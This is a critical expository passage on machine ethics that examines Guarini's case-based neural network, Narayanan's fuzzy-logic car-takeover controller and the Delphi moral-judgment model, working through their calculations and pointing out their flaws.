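The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, denies that moral judgment depends on general principles. Critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong. Dancy suggested that neural networks might provide an answer, since they can extend what they have learned to new cases. A network follows rules for calculating outputs and adjusting weights, but nobody has to give it a moral rule.

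Guarini agrees that a verdict need not follow from a rule without exceptions, which he calls a total standard. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill has killed Jack, she has done wrong, whatever else is true. Under a contributory standard, a feature only counts for or against an act, so the killing counts against what Jill did, but the fact that she acted in self-defense may outweigh it. Ross's prima facie duties work in much the same way.

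Guarini uses a weak version, in which the direction of a contribution is fixed but its size can vary. A bank robber's killings may be worse if he planned them in detail, while killing in a defensive war may be less bad if planning keeps it under control. Some conditions can also remove a contribution entirely. For example, breaking a promise may not count against someone who couldn't have kept it.

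To find out whether his network had acquired contributory standards, Guarini gave it incomplete cases:

- "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, came out impermissible, although he had never directly trained the network on such a case.
- "Jill … Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", with a meaningless code in place of the action, came out permissible.

When Jill kills Jack to gain freedom from a burden, the network outputs "impermissible". The natural explanation is that killing counts against an act, freedom from a burden counts for it, and killing weighs more. But a strict holist could reply that the two features contribute separately only when they occur separately, and that killing to gain freedom counts against the act as an indivisible whole.

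### Inside the similarity space

Guarini answers the holist by examining the hidden units. After the network processes a case, its 24 hidden values represent the case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. The arrangement of the points is a by-product of learning the verdicts, since the training did not specify which cases are alike.

Guarini used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the points vary most, and drew each case as a colored cone to show 14 of these directions at once. The first direction separates permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defense, freedom from a burden and relief from extreme suffering move it the other way. Another direction determines the height of the cones. Among the permissible cases, those with freedom from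 a burden or the saving of many innocents have tall cones, and those with both have even taller ones. These patterns would be hard to explain if every combination counted as an indivisible whole.

The network classifies one abortion case as impermissible, as Guarini trained it to, but the point for this case is closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. The case is based on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagines that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a famous violinist who needs your kidneys to survive. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may have an abortion when her pregnancy results from rape. Guarini labeled the cases to match the view of someone who thinks that you may disconnect yourself but that the abortion is impermissible, because disconnecting the violinist allows him to die while abortion kills. In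 the abortion case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and she is spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy.

"Closer" here means a smaller Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the impermissible cases have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the permissible ones have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A case at 4 is then 4 standard deviations from the impermissible average and only 1.5 from the permissible one, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases even though their average is further away. The result for the abortion case could therefore partly reflect a wider spread among the permissible cases. Guarini says he would accept a better measure, and that contributory standards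 are compatible with many measures. His general argument therefore doesn't depend on Mahalanobis distance, though the position of this particular case may.

He attributes the mismatch to the network's two stages. The freedoms outweigh killing in the weights leading into the hidden units, but the reverse is true in the weights leading to the output. Each feature counts in the same direction at both stages, but by a different amount.

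### What the network shows about particularism

Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) questioned whether Dancy's view can explain why some cases are more alike than others. The later article also argues that if a feature had no tendency to count for or against anything outside the case in which it occurred, nothing learned from old cases would apply to new ones. A learner would then need to store every verdict separately.

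Dancy partly accepts this. He allows features a default direction that the context can cancel or reverse, and holds that only a departure from the default needs explaining. Guarini responds with three versions of a story about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the entrance. In the first, they can get out only by killing him. In the second, they have to wound him gravely, and in the third, they just ask him to make an effort to move. Killing him resembles wounding him far more than asking him to move, even if all three are permissible. The best explanation seems to be that killing still counts against the act in the first version. Some people don't see this until someone makes the comparison, so a feature that keeps its default direction can need explaining too.

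This is a good argument against the idea that killing stops counting whenever something outweighs it. The network is weaker evidence. Guarini chose the features and the labels, and if killing always counts against an act in the training cases, we should expect the network to learn that. Subcase training may also have helped, because it shows the network how each added phrase affects the verdict. With different labels, the hidden units could have learned that a feature can count for an act in some cases and against it in others, as in the example of the third reminder.

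But a network that had learned such a reversal would still be using a general pattern, namely that reminders count against an act once the patient has made up her mind. Particularists need the conditions for such reversals to be so numerous that nobody could state them as a usable principle. Guarini considers this possible. A learner might then depend on strong general tendencies that no one could fully put into words, and he thinks the truth would lie between the two camps. He doesn't claim that his 57-unit network shows that people reason this way.

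### Contrast cases and changing a verdict

People revise moral judgments partly by looking at contrast cases, which are pairs that differ in only one relevant feature. If the verdicts also differ, that feature has to justify the difference. The network's simplest versions of the violinist and abortion cases differ only in that one person allows a death and the other kills. When the motive is revenge, however, both are impermissible. Someone who considers these pairs together may decide that killing is worse than allowing to die but only sometimes changes the verdict, or may decide that the distinction is too weak to justify different verdicts and change her mind about abortion.

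Guarini points out that judging the violinist and abortion cases differently is not a logical contradiction. A person becomes incoherent if she admits that the cases are alike in the ways that matter, judges them differently and can't point to a difference that justifies this. Two people can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either being incoherent.

A plain classifier can't make this kind of revision, because it takes one case at a time and returns one number. A reasoner has to consider two cases together, find the difference between them, judge whether it matters and decide which verdict to give up. Guarini suggests that the position of a case may help with the last step. If someone calls a case impermissible but finds it more similar to permissible ones, she may use those to reach a new verdict. The network has no process for this. Its verdict would change only if someone relabeled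 the case and retrained the network, and retraining might also change its verdicts on other killings.

New concepts are even harder for the network to handle. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no surface features, but someone who learns what autonomy is may suddenly see that both acts violate it. The network would need new input codes and more training, and Guarini doubts that retraining on every case could explain how quickly people change their view.

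Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow a million comparisons of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to the other", and that using a full truth table to check them all for consistency would take 2^1,000,000 steps. He concludes that deliberate revision has to work with a few cases at a time.

### Transparency and autonomy

Narayanan concludes that such networks lack transparency and autonomy. The charge about transparency is too strong if it means that nobody can find out what the network has learned. Guarini identified which features favour each verdict and found a case where the network's two stages disagree. But he needed statistical tools and much interpretation, and someone who examined only the similarity space might have predicted the wrong verdict on the abortion case. A clause in MedEthEx is easier to check because the program uses the same clause to reach its decision.

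*Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks* (Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging learned systems by the standards people apply to human agents, without demanding that they always behave ethically. Not demanding perfection is reasonable, but people can also ask a human agent for her reasons, and may discover a bad one before she acts on it again.

The charge about autonomy is correct for Guarini's network, which doesn't choose actions, find the relevant features or correct its own verdicts. Most of this is also true of MedEthEx, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks. *Artificial Moral Cognition*, which lists Guarini among its forerunners, describes a model that combines neural networks with simulated evolution and is meant to reach "a certain level of autonomy".

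Guarini grants that his network can't offer reasons to itself or to anyone else. He suggests that a second process could use the network's hidden values to compare cases, put its implicit standards into words and argue from them. But he warns that this process might describe the standards wrongly. People make this mistake too, which may be why Thomson's violinist example surprises some opponents of abortion. A care robot that made it could give a nurse reasons that had little to do with its decision.

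## Fuzzy logic in Narayanan's driving controller

Guarini's network computes with degrees, but it has no rules that a person can read. With fuzzy logic, people write the rules in ordinary terms such as "late" or "high risk", and a program calculates how far each term applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and engineers have since used them in washing machines, cameras and industrial plants. MathWorks' *Fuzzy Logic Toolbox User's Guide* (2018), for the engineering software MATLAB, quotes Zadeh as saying that one can almost always build the same product without fuzzy logic, but that fuzzy is "faster and cheaper".

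Ajit Narayanan, who objected to the other techniques, chose fuzzy logic for his own ethical reasoner. He believed he was the first to demonstrate ethical decisions with fuzzy logic.

### Degrees instead of thresholds

An ordinary set either contains something or doesn't, which leads to abrupt thresholds like EthEl's. A fuzzy set has a membership function, a curve that gives the degree to which each value belongs. If the care robot has a fuzzy set for "overdue" doses, the curve might stay at 0 until a dose is one hour late, then rise in a straight line to 1 at five hours. A dose three hours late is then overdue to degree 0.5.

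The 0.5 describes how well the word "overdue" fits. It is not a probability, because the robot knows exactly how late the dose is. Fuzzy logic therefore helps with vague words but not much with missing or wrong facts.

Suppose the robot also rates its patient as confused to degree 0.8 and lucid to degree 0.2, and has two rules:

- If the dose is overdue and the patient is confused, calling the nurse is urgent.
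- If the dose is not overdue and the patient is lucid, calling the nurse is not urgent.

MathWorks' *Fuzzy Inference Process* describes the usual way to get a decision from such rules. The program first calculates how strongly each rule applies, or "fires". When "and" joins a rule's conditions, this strength is normally the minimum of their values. At three hours, the first rule fires at min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 and the second at min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2.

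The conclusions are fuzzy sets too. On a scale of urgency from 0 to 10, suppose that "not urgent" covers everything from 0 to 4 and "urgent" everything from 6 to 10. The program cuts each set off at the strength of its rule, which leaves a block of height 0.2 on the left and one of height 0.5 on the right. It then combines the blocks into one shape and finds the shape's center of gravity:

output = ∫ *y* μ(*y*) d*y* / ∫ μ(*y*) d*y*

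Here μ(*y*) is the height of the shape at *y*. The left block has an area of 0.8 and its center at 2. The right block has an area of 2 and its center at 8. The output is (0.8 × 2 + 2 × 8) / 2.8, or about 6.3.

The output would be 5.3 at two hours and 6.7 at four hours, so the case for calling the nurse strengthens gradually. But the robot must still either call or not call, so someone has to set a threshold on the output instead of on the inputs.

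### Three sensors and six principles

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, asks when a car may take control from a human driver who is in danger of crashing, and when it should hand control back. Three sensors report the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's position in its lane and its speed. The first two use a scale from 1 to 10 on which higher readings are more dangerous, so a distance reading of 8 means that the car is much too close. Each reading can be "low risk" or "high risk" to some degree:

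| Sensor | "Low risk" falls from 1 to 0 | "High risk" rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | between 5 and 6 | between 5 and 6 |
| Lane | between 8 and 9 | between 7 and 8 |
| Speed | between 40 and 80 mph | between 40 and 80 mph |

A right/wrong reasoner and a good/bad reasoner each turn the three readings into a number from 1 to 10. A third component, the "virtuous meta-ethical controller", combines the two numbers into a decision. Each component has two principles:

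1. If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, taking control is wrong.
2. If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, taking control is right.
3. If distance, lane and speed are all low risk, taking control is bad.
4. If distance, lane and speed are all high risk, taking control is good.
5. If taking control is right and good, the virtuous action is to take control.
6. If taking control is wrong and bad, the virtuous action is not to take control.

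Narayanan describes the first reasoner as deontological because it deals with the duty to take control, and the second as consequentialist because it is supposed to consider how a takeover affects the driver's autonomy. The third component reflects virtue ethics, on the view that a good controller considers both the duty and the effect on autonomy.

The program doesn't do what these labels suggest. No sensor measures anything about the driver's autonomy, such as whether she is awake or has told the car to leave her alone. According to the published parameters, the two reasoners use the same readings and, apart from an apparent misprint, the same input curves. Only their output curves differ. Their conditions are also identical, so "right" and "good" always fire at the same strength. A takeover that is right but bad therefore can't arise, and neither of the last two principles would cover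 it if it did. Such conflicts are the main reason to want an ethical reasoner.

### Two cases worked through

Suppose the distance reading is 8, the lane reading is 9 and the car is travelling at 70 mph. Distance and lane are both high risk to degree 1. Speed is high risk to degree (70 − 40) / 40 = 0.75. The minimum of these three degrees is 0.75, so "taking control is right" and "taking control is good" both fire at 0.75. The low-risk principles don't fire, because the distance is low risk to degree 0.

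The curve for "right" is 0 up to an output of 4, rises in an S shape to 1 at 7 and stays there. When it is cut off at 0.75, its center of gravity is about 7.6. The curve for "good" rises earlier, between 2 and 6, so its center of gravity is lower, at about 6.8. In the combining controller, 7.6 counts as "right" to degree 0.86 and 6.8 counts as "good" to degree 1, so the fifth principle fires at 0.86 and the final output is about 6.5. Narayanan treats a final output of 6 or more as a reason to take over, so the car takes control.

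That seems sensible, since the driver is speeding along the edge of her lane, close behind another vehicle. But the numbers hardly change when the speed does:

| Speed (distance 8, lane 9) | Strength of "right" and "good" | Right/wrong output | Good/bad output | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 41 mph | 0.025 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 70 mph | 0.75 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
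| 80 mph or more | 1 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

At 41 mph the principle barely applies, yet the car takes over with almost the same final output as at 80 mph. Cutting off a curve at a lower height makes the shape flatter, but it still covers the same part of the scale, so its center of gravity hardly moves. The care robot's output changed smoothly because its two rules fired together and pushed it in opposite directions. This controller works almost like a switch except when its high-risk and low-risk principles fire together, which happens only when distance is between 5 and 6, lane is between 7 and 9, and speed is between 40 and 80 mph, or about 1% of the possible combinations.

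Narayanan complained, among other things, that inductive logic couldn't represent how the case for respecting a driver's autonomy gets stronger or weaker as sensor data changes continuously. His own controller mostly can't do this either, though better output curves would help.

In the second case, the distance reading is again 8, but the car is in the middle of its lane (a reading of 3) and travelling at 90 mph. Distance and speed are fully high risk, and lane position is fully low risk. The high-risk principles fire at min(1, 0, 1) = 0 and the low-risk ones at min(0, 1, 0) = 0. No principle fires, even though the driver is tailgating at 90 mph.

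Three sensors that can each indicate low or high risk give eight combinations, and the principles cover only two of them. If all readings were equally likely, then about half the time no principle would fire.

### What the grey state means

Narayanan sorts the final outputs into three classes. An output below 5 means there is no ethical reason for the car to take over, and an output of 6 or more means it should. Outputs in between fall in a "grey state", which he attributes to mitigating circumstances, such as a low risk of collision or a low speed. On this reading, a grey output means there are considerations on both sides that roughly balance.

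In the rules that a program learned from the outputs of Narayanan's controller, the grey state is defined as right/wrong and good/bad outputs of exactly 5.5, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 10. This suggests that the grey state doesn't reflect a careful balance of risks, which would be unlikely to produce the same number every time.

Narayanan ran the controller in Simulink, MATLAB's simulation environment. According to MathWorks' *Evaluate fuzzy inference system*, when no rule fires, the fuzzy logic block returns the midpoint of the output's range, which here is 5.5. MathWorks' *evalfisOptions* gives the same default for another way of running such a system. Both describe later releases than the one he used, but the default fits his numbers exactly. If both reasoners return 5.5, the fifth and sixth principles each fire at 0.5 and the final output is also 5.5, which matches the average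 of 5.50 he reports for the grey class.

Two principles that fired equally strongly would also give 5.5, but that can happen only in the small region where they overlap. The learned rule for the grey state covers distance readings from 0.48 to 9.86. At 0.48, the high-risk principles can't fire, and the low-risk ones would have pulled the outputs below 5.5 if they had fired, so no principle fired there. The ranges in the learned rules also fit sensors that follow sine waves. If the sensors did follow sine waves, the two sets of principles never fired together during the simulation, and neither fired about 57% of the time.

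Narayanan doesn't discuss this explanation, which follows from his parameters and the software's documentation. If it is right, the grey state contains the situations nobody wrote a principle for, including the car tailgating at 90 mph.

A car at Narayanan's level 6 returns control to the driver when it is morally undecided. It might treat a missing rule as indecision and return control just when the driver is most likely to crash.

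Other software doesn't fill the gap automatically. NI's *LabVIEW PID and Fuzzy Logic Toolkit API Reference* requires the designer to specify the output when no rule applies, and suggests leaving the previous output unchanged. A car that did this would keep control if it already had it and otherwise leave it with the driver, so the same readings could lead to opposite decisions. This may or may not be a good policy, but at least the designer would have had to choose it.

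A designer could fill the gap by writing rules for the other six combinations, for example that taking control is right if distance and speed are both high risk, whatever the lane reading. But Narayanan wanted a minimal set of principles that everyone could accept, and people might disagree about these combinations. Few would object to leaving a safe driver alone or to stopping one who is dangerous in every respect. The care robot's two rules have the same gap, since neither fires when a fully lucid patient is five hours late with her pill, which is the case in which her nurse and her daughter are most likely to disagree.

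### Learning from its own output

Narayanan calls his system "autometric", because it generates the data from which it learns its moral rules. In the simulation, speed went through one full cycle, lane position through two and distance through four. This produced 308 samples, which the controller's own final output sorted into the three classes:

| Class | Samples | Average final output |
|---|---|---|
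| No reason to take over | 227 (73.7%) | 4.69 |
| Grey | 20 (6.5%) | 5.50 |
| Take over | 61 (19.8%) | 6.48 |

The shares are a poor guide to how common each state is, because the software took more samples when the model was changing quickly and fewer when it was steady. A long grey period could therefore produce only a few samples.

Learning programs then had to predict the class from the three sensor readings and the two reasoners' outputs. NNge, a rule-learning program, classified all 308 samples correctly, and did so again in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a program on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.

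The task was very easy, because two thresholds on one reasoner's output would classify every sample. In the learned rules, that output lies between 4.75 and 5.46 when there is no reason to take over, is exactly 5.5 in the grey state, and lies between 7.03 and 7.73 when the car should take over.

A neural network did slightly worse. The first version, with three hidden units, put all 20 grey samples in the takeover class and scored 93.5%. A version with four hidden units learned all the samples, but in cross-validation it got 15 of the 20 grey samples wrong and scored 95.13%. After ten times as much training, its reported accuracy rose to 98.43%. Narayanan says two grey samples were still wrong, which would give an accuracy of 99.35%, so one of the figures must be a mistake. Either way, the network had trouble with only the smallest class, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

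A more basic limitation is that the controller supplied all the labels for when a takeover was justified, without input from drivers, ethicists or crash records. A perfect score means that a learner recovered the function Narayanan had already programmed. If he had swapped "right" and "wrong" in the principles, the learners could have scored just as well.

The learned rules don't even recover that function fully. The takeover rule applies when distance is between 5 and 10, lane between 8.04 and 10, and speed between 66.1 and 85.4 mph. Narayanan ignores the upper limits, because they reflect only the highest values that occurred in the simulation, and concludes that a takeover is virtuous at over 66 mph. But the lower limit on speed comes from the simulation too. The controller would take over at 41 mph if the car were too close and at the edge of its lane, but the simulation produced no such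 sample. A car that followed the learned rule literally would not take over until 66.1 mph.

He also examined which of the two reasoners has more influence. A cluster analysis found the final output closer to the right/wrong output (a distance of 104.47) than to the good/bad one (137.93). He takes this to mean that the controller gives more weight to duty, which he thinks may suit cars, while a nursing robot might give more to its patients' autonomy. But in a regression that explained 97% of the variation in the final output, the good/bad output had a coefficient of 0.67 and the right/wrong output only 0.22.

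Clustering compares the values themselves, while regression estimates how much the final output changes with one input when the others stay fixed. The two reasoners' outputs rise and fall together because they have the same inputs, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects. The learned rules also seem to swap the reasoners' names, since they attribute outputs of up to 7.73 to the good/bad reasoner, whose curves can't produce more than about 7. If the same mistake affected the other analyses, both findings would reverse and still disagree.

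The rule for handing control back has a different weakness. Narayanan suggests that the car return control when it enters the "no reason to take over" state from another state. Suppose a driver falls asleep and the car takes over, brakes and moves to the middle of its lane. All three readings now indicate low risk, so the car hands control back to a driver who is still asleep.

### A child or an adult

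Narayanan adapted the controller to a dilemma in which a child is crossing the road and the car can't stop in time. The car can brake and go straight on, or brake and swerve onto the pavement, where it will almost certainly kill an adult. He writes that one possible decision is to swerve because the child's life counts for more.

The adapted controller has three inputs: the risk of death from going straight, the risk of death from swerving, and the age of the pedestrian ahead. The first two feed a right/wrong reasoner, whose two principles are that swerving is right if going straight is high risk and swerving is low risk, and wrong if the risks are reversed. A good/bad reasoner uses only age. If the pedestrian is young, avoiding her is good. If not, failing to avoid her is "not bad". Narayanan says this does not permit running over older people and applies only when someone will be hurt whatever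 the car does. Under two final principles, the car swerves if swerving is right and avoiding the pedestrian is good, and goes straight if both judgments are reversed.

Someone counts as fully young up to the age of 20, and not at all young from 30. The final outputs of a simulation with 26 samples had a median of 6.02, which Narayanan used to divide "go straight" from "swerve". The rule learner then produced three rules. Roughly, the car goes straight if the person ahead is over 30, and swerves if the person is 20 or younger and swerving is the right thing to do. Under the third rule, it goes straight if the person is under 25 but the risk of death from swerving is very high.

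Suppose the child in Narayanan's case is eight and the risk of death is 9 out of 10 either way. Both risks are high, so neither right/wrong principle applies, and the first reasoner returns 5.5. The dilemma the controller was built for therefore falls into another gap between the principles. The age reasoner returns about 6.9, in favor of avoiding the child. The final output is then just under 6, slightly below the dividing line. The third learned rule also covers the case, and the car goes straight and hits the child.

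The controller reached that decision because Narayanan divided the outputs at their median. Dividing them at the midpoint of the scale, 5.5, would have made the car swerve and kill the adult. The median depends on which 26 situations happened to occur in a simulation, so who dies depends on them too. Many people would defend the decision because the adult on the pavement had nothing to do with the danger, but that isn't why the controller reached it.

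The rule for people over 30 is worse. It applies when the right/wrong output is from 3.23 to 7.77. A high number on this scale means swerving is right, but Narayanan reads these numbers as a moderate to high risk of death from swerving. An output of 7.77 is possible only if going straight is high risk and swerving is low risk. Read literally, the rule has the car drive into a 40-year-old when it could have swerved with little danger to anyone.

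In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had already published rules for automated driving that prohibit distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also held that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't, which seems to protect the adult on the pavement.

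The controller breaks the first of these rules, since its good/bad reasoner uses only age. Someone could still argue for giving children priority, because they have more of their lives ahead of them and are worse at judging traffic. But the controller couldn't apply that view consistently, because it has only the age of the person in front of the car, so a toddler on the pavement would count for no more than an adult. Whichever view is correct, Narayanan describes all the principles in the dilemma as uncontroversial, and that can't be true of one that a national commission has prohibited.

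### Does self-generated data reduce bias?

Narayanan presents the self-generated data as a major advantage, because a machine that learns from it is less likely to pick up human prejudices. This is true of one kind of bias, the kind learned from records of human behavior. A system trained on records of human driving might learn to follow cyclists too closely because many drivers do. His controller can't pick up the habit this way because it isn't trained on such records.

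But the designer's choices still shape all of its data. The curves of the takeover controller alone require 72 numbers, though many of these just mark the ends of a scale. People also chose the sensors, the principles, the path of the simulation and the boundaries between the classes. In the dilemma, the learned rules change at ages 20 and 30, which are the two corners of the curve that Narayanan drew for "young". If he had drawn the corners at 60 and 70, the program would have learned to swerve for pensioners. So the learning step reproduced his own assumption in its results. It also added distortions, such as the limit of 66 mph.

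Narayanan accepts that people must supply the first principles and curves, and says that restricting them to this role minimizes the danger of bias. He also suggests that a machine could experiment with different curves through simulated evolution. The machine would then need a standard for comparing the curves, and a standard based on its own output could only confirm what it already did. A better test would compare the controller's decisions with those of people who had no part in designing it, as the Andersons did with their panel of ethicists. Drivers and road safety experts could judge a few dozen takeovers, including some from the six missing combinations.

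Narayanan uses the same method in his 2023 review, which describes a simulation that generates a thousand sample "case studies" for training a car, a battlefield drone or another robot. A thousand samples would cover more of the possible situations than 308, but their labels would still come from the controller itself. Sholla and Reshi, in *Ethical reasoning in technology*, a review accepted in October 2024, conclude that no computational approach has yet settled how to give machines ethical reasoning.

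### Ethics by numbers

Narayanan concludes from his controller that machines in general may need a "metric-based ethics", in which right and good are quantities. Philosophers have reasoned about ethics almost entirely in qualitative terms, and he expects critics to call his proposal "ethics by numbers". In 2019 he wrote that it may be the best approach. By 2023 he considered it the only one, "since fundamentally machines work in and on numbers".

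Although computers store everything as numbers, designers can choose whether a machine's ethical judgments should be quantities. A novel's plot does not become quantitative when a computer stores the text as numbers. Bringsjord's prover and the Andersons' learned clauses run on the same kind of hardware as Narayanan's controller, but the prover returns a proof and the clauses return a preference between two actions.

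If a method uses quantities, the numbers should mean something, and it is hard to say what they mean in Narayanan's controller. On a scale from 1 to 10, the right/wrong reasoner returns about 4.8 when "taking control is wrong" is completely true and 7.7 when "taking control is right" is completely true. The reasoner's output is a center of gravity, which can't reach the ends of the scale. Because Narayanan drew the two curves differently, full wrongness is 0.7 below the midpoint while full rightness is 2.2 above it. This asymmetry has no moral significance, since an engineer could change all the numbers by redrawing the curves without changing her mind about any takeover.

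An advantage of the method is that people can inspect it. Anyone with the published parameters and a calculator can find the missing principles and the sudden jump at 40 mph, and can trace an age limit to the curve that set it. Once a designer had decided what the car ought to do, she could correct most of these faults in an afternoon.

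## Large neural networks in Delphi and in robots run by language models

A person can check Narayanan's controller with a calculator, which is impossible with a large language model. Guarini's network had a little over 200 weights and accepted only cases built from a fixed set of phrases. Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, has about 11 billion weights and accepts any sentence a user types.

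A language model learns in the same basic way as Guarini's network, by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. At first it is trained only to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text, a task unrelated to ethics. People often write that lying to a friend is wrong, so a model that predicts words well will complete "Lying to a friend is" with "wrong". Along with spelling and geography, it picks up moral opinions, including some that most people would be ashamed of.

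Developers then train the model further. They can show it situations that people have judged and adjust its weights until it gives the same verdicts, which is how Delphi learned. They can also have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. In a method called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, the language model criticizes and revises its own answers against them, and the results replace the human comparisons as training data.

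### A textbook of 1.7 million judgments

Delphi first appeared in the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The final article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. About 1.5 million come from a dataset of everyday social rules. The rest come from short moral stories, offensive social media posts and a set of clear-cut moral situations. Paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans, had made the judgments, which the Delphi team used unchanged.

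About 1.2 million entries pair a situation with a verdict. From these, Delphi learns to classify a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to add a short phrase such as "it's rude". The other 478,000 entries are statements to agree or disagree with. The team produced many of these automatically. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the right answer. Because one human judgment can produce several entries, people made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments.

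The team started from UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with extra training on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, one has to know what electricity does to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

Delphi's best feature is its response to context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Throwing a ball is okay, throwing a metal ball is dangerous and throwing a meatball is rude. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with more or less added context. When the context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction. When the size of the change was also counted, Delphi agreed with people 74.5% of the time. The Andersons and Guarini had to list the relevant features beforehand.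 Delphi responds to context without such a list, which is close to what particularists wanted from a neural network.

### How good are the verdicts?

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples that they had kept out of its training. Three workers checked each answer, and the majority decided whether it was acceptable. The team compared Delphi with several of OpenAI's language models:

| Model | Preparation for the test | Accuracy |
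|---|---|---|
| Delphi | trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | a few examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% |

The article gives 79.5% as the best result of the other models and concludes that developers need to teach morality to language models explicitly. But GPT-3 scored higher when its prompt included a few examples, which can't have taught it much about ethics and probably showed it what kind of answer the test required. Delphi also reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data. Much of its lead may therefore come from learning how these particular workers expressed their judgments. The comparison is also weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer than GPT-4.

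Members of the public soon found odd verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi rated becoming a robot as "bad" but becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team as admitting that Delphi has trouble with acts that may be illegal, such as running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a user asks Delphi about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi calls $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. These verdicts are in a sensible order, but they put the limit far above what nearly any parent could spend.

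Visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist and sexist statements and verdicts approving of genocide. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

The team later measured bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements overall, and with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the team changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore come from the original wording, which can also be read as a description of the world, where many poor people can't exercise their rights. The right answer in this test is always yes, so a program that agreed with everything would appear unbiased.

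Delphi's accuracy on customs is also uneven. It rates greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it rates eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### Is a poll a moral judgment?

Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Even if Delphi learns perfectly, they argue, it can only mimic the people whose judgments it learned from. They assume that its training maximizes a quantity of this kind:

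Σ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *s*ₙ is a situation, *j*ₙ is a worker's judgment of it, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that judgment. Suppose 70% of workers judge a certain lie to be wrong and 30% judge it to be okay. If *p* is now the probability of "wrong", training maximizes 0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This expression is largest when 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.7, the same as the share of workers who chose "wrong". If the model then prints only its most probable answer, the user sees "it's wrong" and doesn't learn that 30% of the workers disagreed.

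The formula does not depend on whether the workers were right. If they had lived in a society that accepted slavery, the same training would have produced a model that labelled slavery acceptable, and its accuracy could have been just as high.

Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 article. They write that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions. They present Delphi as a way to predict moral judgments. An advantage of learning from many people, in their view, is that researchers rely less on their own values than if they chose the principles themselves. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have a lot in common.

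Delphi's developers trace its method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. But Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent people, who know the facts and have thought about them calmly. A worker paid to label one situation after another may not meet that standard.

The reply is reasonable for a program that only predicts. A warning that most people would be appalled by a robot's next action could be useful to the robot, even though most people are sometimes wrong. But a robot that acts on the prediction uses the majority's view as a standard, whether or not its designers endorse that view.

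Rawls later argued that a moral theory should correct principles in light of judgments and vice versa. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi along these lines. Given a situation, the program generates paraphrases of it, splits it into parts and has Delphi judge each one. It also applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions among these judgments and calculates which ones to discard so that the rest fit together as well as possible. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rates "achieve a greater good" positive and "mass genocide" negative. The rule against killing also counts against the act, and the final verdict is negative.

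The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative questions from the public website and 2% worse on the Norm Bank. It is also easier to inspect, because a user can see which judgments led to the result. However, the researchers have to choose the ten rules, so their own values again influence the results.

### A written constitution for a robot

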